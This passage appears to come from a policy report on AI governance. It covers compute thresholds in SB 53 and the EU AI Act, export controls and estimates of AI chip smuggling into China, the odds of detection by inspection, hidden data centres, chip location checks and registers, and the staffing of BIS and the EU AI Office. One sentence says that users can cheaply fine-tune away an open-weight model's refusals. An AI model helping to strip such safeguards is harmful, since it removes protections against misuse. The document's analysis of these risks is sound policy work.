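Developers also improve models after training by connecting them to search engines and other software, having several copies work together, or letting a model reason for longer before it answers. If these methods improve a model as much as a *g*-fold increase in training compute would, the training compute required falls to *C(t)/g*. If *g* is 5, for illustration, better training methods need to supply only the remaining factor of two in a tenfold fall, which takes 8 months instead of 27 when *h* is 8 months. The real gain varies a lot from task to task.

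The laws account for some of these gains. SB 53 counts the computation a developer uses for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Most modifications use far less. Neither law's threshold counts the computation a model uses while answering.

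Each year, a fixed threshold also covers more models that nobody worries about. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and many of these models will be much less capable than the best ones. Regulators then spend time on them while a more dangerous model may fall below the threshold.

### After the weights are public

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model after release. Once it publishes the weights, none of these steps affects the copies that other people hold. Users can train away the model's refusals with far less computation than it took to train the model, and a later law can't recall the files. BIS's control on weights applied only to closed models, so a developer could have escaped it by publishing them.

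Even then, governments can restrict the chips needed to serve millions of users, require hosting companies to take the files down, and prosecute people who use a model to commit crimes. But one user may need only a few chips, which the 758-chip limit on rented computing does not restrict.

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese. They trail the best public models by some months, and the unreleased models of leading laboratories by more. A threshold that controls only closed models therefore delays the spread of a similar ability to anyone with suitable hardware by roughly that long. A delay of a few months can be valuable, for example if software companies use it to repair flaws that the new models can find, but it is not much use against a danger that takes years to prepare for, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus.

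Rules on open models have to take effect before release, through testing or a duty to withhold the weights. The government with authority over the developer is best placed to impose them. The European Union can set conditions for selling a Chinese model in Europe, but it can't stop a company in Beijing from putting the weights online.

### Keeping a definition up to date

If an agency can change the number, legislators don't have to pass a new law each time. The AI Act gives this power to the European Commission, though Parliament or the Council can object. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

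Delegation did not make BIS especially quick. It issued its chip rules as interim final rules, partly to prevent stockpiling, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), but the two corrections still took 13 and 17 months. Faster procedures don't help much if officials have not noticed that the definition is out of date. The Institute for Progress says AI researchers had seen the importance of inference chips almost a year before its own report, and it recommends a government team of technical experts to watch for such changes.

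Quick changes also make it hard for companies to plan. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with published limits, then announced a $5.5 billion loss when the government restricted it. More notice would be fairer, but it gives buyers time to stock up. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese companies stockpile equipment and parts. When plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months early in 2024, Huawei bought a year's supply.

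BIS damaged legal certainty more seriously in November 2026, when it reinterpreted its old rule. It now says that since 2023, "for an entity" has covered chips whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and that companies in violation should report themselves (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). Many of these companies had relied on BIS's earlier advice about cloud services. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable, which seems fair. Reinterpreting rules this way gives companies less reason to trust an agency's later guidance.

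A legislature could instead write a schedule into the law, so that a threshold halves every eight months. Companies would know every limit in advance. But after five years, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to about 5.5 × 10²², which 100 H100s could perform in about a week. Universities and small start-ups would then need permission for ordinary work. A schedule also depends on an estimate of *h* that could be badly wrong.

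A rule with several criteria is harder to design around if meeting any one of them is enough, which it wasn't under the 2022 chip rule. The AI Act lets the Commission place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in the stricter class because of its abilities or its number of users. These criteria measure danger more closely than training compute does, but a developer can't be sure before training how the Commission will classify its model. Tests of ability can also be inconclusive, as Anthropic found when it tested for abilities in biology.

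More criteria also make a rule harder to follow. Commenters on the 2022 rule complained that only a small group of experts could understand it and that there were several ways to calculate a chip's performance. They also objected to a clause that covered any product with similar performance elsewhere on the control list. BIS denied that the rule was so hard to understand, but it defined the calculation more precisely and replaced the catch-all clause with nine named categories. These changes gave exporters more certainty, but the rule could now miss products that fit none of the nine categories.

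Some rules apply to companies instead of products. SB 53 partly does this through its revenue test. A company can't change its revenue as easily as Nvidia changed a chip's transfer rate, and the duties continue when the company changes its training methods. But a company-based rule can burden a large firm's harmless projects and miss a small firm with a dangerous one. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, more small firms will have dangerous projects.

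A Chinese company could also try to escape the controls through a spin-off, so the November 2026 rule requires exporters to consider who directly or indirectly controls a data centre's customers. The rule also covers customers from other countries that train models for a Chinese company. An exporter can read a chip's TPP off a data sheet, but it has to rely largely on what a data centre in Malaysia tells it about who controls the centre's customers.

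## How violations are found and missed

An exporter that relies on what a data centre in Malaysia tells it will sometimes be lied to. Nobody can directly measure the detection rate, which is the share of violations that ever come to light, because violations that stay hidden cannot be counted. Inspectors can control how many places they visit, and simple probability shows how much those visits achieve.

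### What random checks achieve

Suppose an agency visits a random share *s* of all sites each year, *v* of the sites are breaking the rule, and a visit always exposes a breach. The agency misses any one violator with probability 1 − *s*. If there are many sites, it misses all of them with probability of about (1 − *s*)ᵛ, so its chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − s)ᵛ

If the agency visits 5% of sites a year and ten are in breach, it has about a 40% chance of inspecting at least one of them, but each violator has only a 5% chance of being inspected. Even a site that breaks the rule for ten years is more likely than not to escape inspection throughout.

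If there is only one violator, the chance of finding it equals the share of sites inspected. An agency that wants to be 90% sure of finding one secret weapons plant must visit 90% of the sites. A treaty on superintelligence would face the same problem, because its drafters treat even one violation as intolerable. An agency that only wants to know whether smuggling is common can learn a lot from a small sample.

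In practice, inspectors also miss some violations. If they detect a breach on only half of their visits to violators, the chance of finding at least one of the ten violators falls from 40% to 22%.

Agencies find more violators when they have some idea where to look. Suppose tips and shipping records let the agency pick out a group with a tenth of the sites and five of the ten violators. If it makes all its visits there, it reaches half the sites in the group and has a 97% chance of finding at least one violator. A violator's average risk of being found rises from 5% to 25%. But the five violators outside the group run no risk, so it makes sense to keep some visits random.

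All of this assumes that the agency has a list of sites. For a site that is missing from the list, *s* is zero.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbade it to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the sites it had declared. The inspectors measured the nuclear material and found that the amounts matched what the government had reported.

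After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research centre they had been visiting for years, in buildings outside their routine inspections. They had not found it earlier because those inspections were meant to confirm that declared material had not gone missing. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had not used that power to look for a secret programme.

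In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement meant to help inspectors find undeclared nuclear work. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes at two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium, which may reveal enrichment that ended years earlier.

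About 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections into force, but it is voluntary, and a state with something to hide has the most reason to stay out. Iran applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. Inspectors first visited Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in February 2003, six months after an Iranian opposition group had revealed it.

Export controls depend heavily on older kinds of checks, such as end-use checks, in which an official visits a buyer to confirm that an exported good is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. The official may notice that servers are missing but can't tell where they went, and servers that are there during the visit can be moved the following week.

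### Estimates of smuggled chips

Diversion means moving a controlled good from its declared buyer or destination to a forbidden one. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the range corresponds to a share from about a fifth to more than half. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

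Epoch reached the figure in two ways, one starting where chips leave the legal supply chain and the other in the Chinese market where dealers sell them.

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from legal suppliers | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

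For the diversion route, Epoch listed the cases in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to allow for undiscovered cases.

The size of that increase depends on the detection rate. Epoch's central assumption is that 25% of diverted computing power has been detected, so each chip in a known case represents four diverted chips. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote says 10% to 60%. Each known chip would represent ten diverted chips at a 10% detection rate and 1.25 at 80%. The same evidence can therefore support totals that differ by a factor of eight, which is the main reason the final range is so wide.

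Epoch has no direct evidence for its estimate of a 25% detection rate for chip smuggling. It drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25% and 33% of cases are detected. It expects a higher rate than for some other kinds of smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but it means investigators often detect the smuggling after the chips have arrived.

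The list is also very uneven, with two cases making up almost nine tenths of it. In the larger one, US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived. The other is a gap of 50,000 chips between what Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported and what Nvidia counted at its sites. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. Without these two cases, the list would hold about 30,000 H100-equivalents, and the same method would have produced a far smaller estimate. Another discovery of that size could raise the estimate just as sharply.

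For the resale route, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. It assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, with most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then scaled the result up, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters can find. Because both the number of dealers and their sales are uncertain, the estimate has a very wide range, with a long tail of high values.

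The results of the two routes overlap enough to be reassuring, but the routes are not independent, because they share five cases and rely on the same newspapers. Epoch combined them by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the range because a high draw from one is often averaged with a low draw from the other. If both routes err in the same direction, the true uncertainty is wider than the range in the table.

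An earlier estimate appears in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its central figure is 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000, but Epoch built its resale route on the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that such data is patchy and probably unreliable.

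Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference well, since a smuggler has to deceive customs officers in Malaysia but has less reason to lie on arrival in China, which does not ban the sale of these chips. Part of the gap may have innocent causes, because countries often classify the same shipment differently or disagree about goods in transit. At the prices in the four largest cases on Epoch's list, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. That is well below the central estimate, but it covers only Malaysia.

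Other evidence has appeared since April. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports an allegation by The Information, a technology news site, that one network moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion to China. Reuters could not verify it. If true, that is more chips than Epoch's entire list, although the two may partly overlap. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records for individual shipments and identified 50 between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The difference between the two dollar figures probably reflects how little an outsider can prove from paperwork more than it reflects the amount of smuggling.

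Border officers stop some of the traffic. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million and declared as electrical components (Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026)). Officials linked the servers to a group behind five attempts, including one in June, when they seized 72 servers. But the October shipment was worth less than half a percent of the gap in the trade data.

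### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia long disputed that much smuggling was taking place. In Taiwan in 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). He also argued that AI servers were too big and heavy to smuggle in large numbers, since one Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*. But cargo companies move objects that heavy every day, and in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, one of them an Nvidia employee, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers with Blackwell chips into China.

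By October 2026 Nvidia maintained that the authorities and the media had found only a negligible amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already had (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Epoch's list contradicts this if the allegations are true, because the chips on it equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Nvidia is right that courts have not tested most of these cases. But it has an interest in the matter because it sells the chips, and when few people are looking for diversion, the absence of proven cases is weak evidence that little of it happens.

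The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) still reported on 1 December Huang's view that there was no evidence of diversion. Two days later, after Congress had questioned him, headlines on CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* reported that he had acknowledged some chips had gone to China.

### Data centres that nobody has declared

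If governments agreed to cap the training of AI models, they would have to find any large group of chips that an owner had not declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small such a site must be for outsiders to miss it. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the most useful sign is the cooling equipment.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders can see | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed |
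|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooling plant, odd for a building of about 2,000 square metres | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on something the size of a shipping container | 4 months |

Data centres above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly visible, but below that size they quickly become hard to tell apart from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every smaller one, though there were only four of those.

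Secret data centres can also be hard to find from electricity records. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Inspectors who made 1,000 visits a year could cover at least three quarters of the first group but only 3% to 10% of the second. A secret site would probably not be listed in either group, so inspectors would have to look for it among the millions of shops, cold stores and offices that use a similar amount of power.

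Satellites would probably miss a hidden site with 1,000 H100s. Such a site could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in under two weeks at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which even 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach. A high limit is therefore much easier to police. But a limit has to come down as training methods improve, and inspectors then have to search for smaller and smaller sites.

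Counting chips is another way to look for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but have located the buildings that house only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster, and it is worryingly high.

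These figures assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Computation leaves no trace comparable to the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors can find, or the banned ozone-depleting gases that scientists can detect in the air far from the factory that released them.

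Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is tentative. It rests on a single analysis of public information, which shows that detection is possible at that size. Smaller sites may also be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. The paper covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer graphics cards. It does not consider the legal and commercial obstacles to inspection, how the United States and China would check each other, or what anyone would do after finding a violation. They say concealment needs much more study.

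### Checking what declared chips are doing

Knowing where the chips are makes inspection easier, but inspectors still have to confirm that the owner isn't using them for forbidden training. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on this problem. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and some add tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, or chip features that report or limit what the chips do.

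One method applies random checks to the training of a model. The developer saves snapshots of the model as it trains. An inspector picks a stretch of training between two snapshots, repeats the computation and checks that it leads from the first to the second. If 5% of the stretches are false and the inspector repeats 60 random ones, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is about 95%. Random checks work much better here than in the case of the ten sites because one developer is liable for every false stretch.

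Monitoring requires the owner to let inspectors or their software near valuable models, which Chatham House thinks China would refuse. If the monitoring is inconclusive, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and checking that they stay off. That works technically when all the chips are in one building, but a government could still order the inspectors out.

### Location checks

A location check could show whether an exported chip is still in the right part of the world. Transformer describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known places. The server sends a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Because nothing travels faster than light, the time *t* between signal and reply limits how far away the chip can be:

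distance ≤ (speed of light × t) / 2

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. An owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy.

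Location checks are good at clearing honest owners but poor at proving guilt. A smuggled chip doesn't have to reply, and one that doesn't reply may be in China, in storage or broken. CNAS suggests letting owners import more chips only if they regularly prove where their existing ones are, which would give them a reason to comply. This should work on a cloud company that wants the next generation of hardware. It would have little effect on a shell company that disappears after one deal, though the seller would learn sooner that something was wrong.

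On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location and identity of their chips (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). It also promised to visit customers after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the world's total, though many of the rest are in the United States, where diversion abroad is less of a concern.

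The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to locate exported chips, but according to Infobae, companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. Sworn statements would add little, because a buyer who lies on an export form can also lie in an affidavit. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the version that a House committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 did not force companies to build in tracking technology and accepted some existing business practices as security measures.

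The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*). The bill is not yet law, and even if it passes, it will only reveal where chips are. Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it could go online.

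### Registers of chips and their owners

A register would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. New chips are unusually easy to register because one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three make the high-speed memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip were registered immediately, governments would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. The present system falls far short of this, as the smuggling estimates show.

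A server rack with 72 restricted Blackwell chips recently turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Its assembler, Gigabyte of Taiwan, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it legally in late 2025 (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)). Gigabyte had its export permits and a signed promise not to resell to forbidden destinations. The serial numbers showed which buyer to question, but only after someone had found the rack in Shanghai.

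CNAS recommends that BIS require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Officials could then compile the notices into a register and check it against the chips they count on site, as nuclear inspectors check material against a facility's records. This information is currently scattered, and Malaysia's trade minister has had to ask Nvidia who its Malaysian buyers are. The November 2026 rule should help somewhat, because exporters now need licences to send certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review. A register would still depend on honest entries, and it couldn't locate chips that owners acquired before it existed.

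### Rewards for informants

Insiders can reveal things that no satellite or register would show, as the Iranian opposition group did with Natanz. Even so, only five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include protections for whistleblowers. Small sites are less likely to have an informant because they employ fewer people.

The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected because of their information (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill still needed House approval. It would also protect employees from retaliation and give BIS 60 days to open an investigation into any credible report. CNAS says several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million. An informant in such a case would receive at least $20 million, which is a strong reason for an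 employee at a server maker to report a suspicious customer.

CNAS modelled its proposal on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. That precedent is encouraging, but the SEC usually deals with companies that have money in the United States. An award based on collected fines is worth nothing if the violator is a foreign shell company with no assets, and American law can do little to protect an informant in Shenzhen. Rewards are therefore likely to work best against manufacturers and large distributors. BIS would also receive more reports, and it has only a handful of export control officers abroad to follow them up.

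## The staff, money and information that regulators have

To act on a tip or a suspicious shipping record, an agency needs enough staff and money, technical expertise, and facts that often only the regulated company has. An agency that is short of staff makes fewer checks and follows them up late. If its staff lack technical skill, they have to accept a company's account of what its chip or model can do. If they can't see the company's records, they depend on what it chooses to report. A bigger budget doesn't always make up for missing records, because extra agents still can't tell who rents a data centre in Malaysia if nobody has to show them the customer list.

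### Eleven officers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security had 11 export control officers abroad in February 2026, according to *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, about 88% of them by export control officers. With 11 officers, that is about 147 checks each, or roughly three a week. One officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have no officer at all, according to the text of a House bill on Congress.wiki.

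Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment, when a visit can still stop a sale to a front company. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, so it made roughly one such visit for every 560 applications. Many applicants are well-known companies that hardly need a visit, but 54 visits are still few for the unfamiliar ones.

The enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to its head, David Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*. Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that he put funding for the whole agency at about $191 million. The servers in the Supermicro case were allegedly worth $2.5 billion, almost 29 times the enforcement budget. That budget also covers much more than chips. The 65 convictions from BIS investigations that year included those of people who had smuggled guns to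 Mexico, a precision grinding machine to Russia, and stolen cars.

Funding has risen since then. As head of BIS, Kessler (2026) testified to Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and he asked for far more money.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
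| Enforcement | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | not given | 299 | 669 |

The agency totals for 2026 and 2027 come from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, which counts only $255 million of the request as enforcement, so the two sources must define enforcement differently. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee put the full $450 million into its spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), but a committee's bill provides no money until it becomes law. In late November, almost two months into the fiscal year, RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) still described the extra agents as awaiting approval.

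New posts can also go unfilled. Kessler said in July that he wanted to raise the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. Four months later, RedState put the number of agents abroad at about a dozen. The 25 probably includes posts that BIS had funded but not filled.

BIS has also been losing staff. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports turnover of nearly 20% and a drop of about 25% in licences processed. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, former officials estimate that up to 50 skilled people left over 18 months, including the agency's main expert on chips. That would be about a tenth of the agency's staff, which *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) puts at 500. The former officials are anonymous and plainly unhappy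 with their old bosses, but the turnover figure supports their account. RedState, citing The Atlantic, adds that three or four agents at a time, out of fewer than 200, had been guarding the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department says that this was temporary and that he faced credible threats.

Unsteady budgets make planning harder. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, about a tenth of BIS's funding, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not done any long-term workforce planning since 2016. Officials said volatile funding discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual budget request (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other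 Agencies GAO Says* (2025)).

### What the auditors found

Two audits by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General show how these shortages affect the work. The first, *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), covers the export controls on Russia and Belarus. The specialists who choose which shipments to check had to search millions of shipping records by hand and track them in spreadsheets. Most of those interviewed either did not know of the agency's guide to picking targets or did not use it. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, and another went back five years. Some new staff could not search certain databases until they had security clearance, so colleagues gave them spreadsheets.

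Targeted checks find more violators than random ones only if the targets are well chosen. BIS could not tell whether it was choosing its targets well. Its software could not combine data from different sources, and the auditors concluded that the agency had no real way to measure how much its checks improved compliance.

Follow-up was slow as well. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers rated 94 Russia-related checks as "unverified", for example because they could not find the buyer. BIS is supposed to put such buyers on a watch list within days, so that their next licence application gets a closer look. In 23 cases this took more than a year, and in 15 it had not happened. Managers blamed the workload after the invasion of Ukraine. BIS had closed seven of the 290 cases it had opened on exports to Russia or Belarus, partly because a case usually takes four or five years. An agent who joins in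 2027 may therefore not see a first big case end until 2031 or later.

The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks there over five years, or about one for every 14,600 of the roughly 9.35 million US exports. The ratio understates coverage because the total includes ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect. More seriously, officers never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, and another 76 stayed open past the agency's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. The case-management system can't send reminders, and managers learned of the missing checks from the auditors.

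More money would pay for better software and more specialists, but it would solve only part of the problem. A 2020 audit had already found that specialists chose targets in different ways and that some checks stayed open for years. BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to find a risky shipment. Writing down a procedure and having a supervisor check a list of open cases would have cost very little. In November 2026 the inspector general opened another review, of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

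### Which cases a small agency picks

An agency with more leads than staff has to choose which ones to pursue. Peters says BIS has concentrated on areas where enforcement is likely to deter the most violations, which is sensible if BIS can identify them. But BIS also has to justify its budget. Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)), and that each agent brings in three to ten times their cost (Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*).

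The money a regulator collects in fines is a good argument to put to a budget committee, but a poor guide to which cases to pursue. A large American manufacturer keeps records, has assets and usually wants to settle. A shell company in Southeast Asia may have no records, no assets and no wish to settle, even if it has shipped more chips to China. An agency that measured itself by fines would therefore tend to pursue the manufacturer. In the first half of fiscal 2026, a single settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials made up $252 million of the roughly $258 million in civil penalties imposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. That doesn't show that the bureau chose badly, since chipmaking equipment may matter more than a few crates of servers. But fines are an odd measure of a regulator's success, because a regulator that deterred every violation would collect none.

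### What only the company knows

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they need the seller's records to know how many should be there. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and visited the site with Singaporean officials a month later, according to MeriTalk.

Agencies also learn a good deal from companies informally. Kamlager-Dove says BIS has stopped its regular training sessions, cancelled a yearly conference that taught more than a thousand companies how to comply, and effectively shut down many of the committees through which outside experts advised it. She is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, but Mondaq's analysis of the 2027 budget request also found nothing in it for guidance or the licence backlog. The request does include 290 agents, 57 analysts and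 38 engineers. The engineers should help BIS judge technical evidence, but the agents will get fewer tips if honest exporters don't know how to recognise a suspicious order.

Regulators have a harder time getting information about AI models than about chips. A chip has a data sheet, and anyone who buys the chip can test it. Outsiders can't examine a model that a company uses only internally, or find out how it behaved during training, unless the company lets them. A regulator of models therefore needs the power to demand documents, and staff who can judge whether the company's responses are adequate.

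### The AI Office's first months

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order changes, impose fines and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. It also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

The EU's AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The regulation and compliance team has 34 people and the AI safety team has 38. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff for the new enforcement tasks, an increase of about a quarter, but these posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and thinks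 they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is probably right for an office of this size, although a smaller developer could then go unexamined for a long time.

The AI Act also provides for a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU, and help with evaluations. This gives the office access to people it could not easily hire. But the members advise part-time, and the office's own staff have to open a case, read the files and defend a decision in court.

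The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers in dealings with the office, which puts him closer to the events. Also, 24 August was a Monday, while the 29th was a Saturday.

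According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety and security, including independent testing and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. The compliance team therefore had about one uncooperative company per member, not counting the companies that cooperated.

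This kind of request is still self-reporting, because the company writes the answer. It is stronger than a voluntary framework because the company can be fined for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer. But to find out whether an answer is misleading, the office may have to test the model itself, which takes far more staff time than sending a letter.

Mätzler reports that the office also has channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The channels should bring in facts that developers would not volunteer. No fine or formal order against a model developer appears to have become public by early December 2026. After four months, that is weak evidence of reluctance to enforce, particularly as the office had only just started asking questions.

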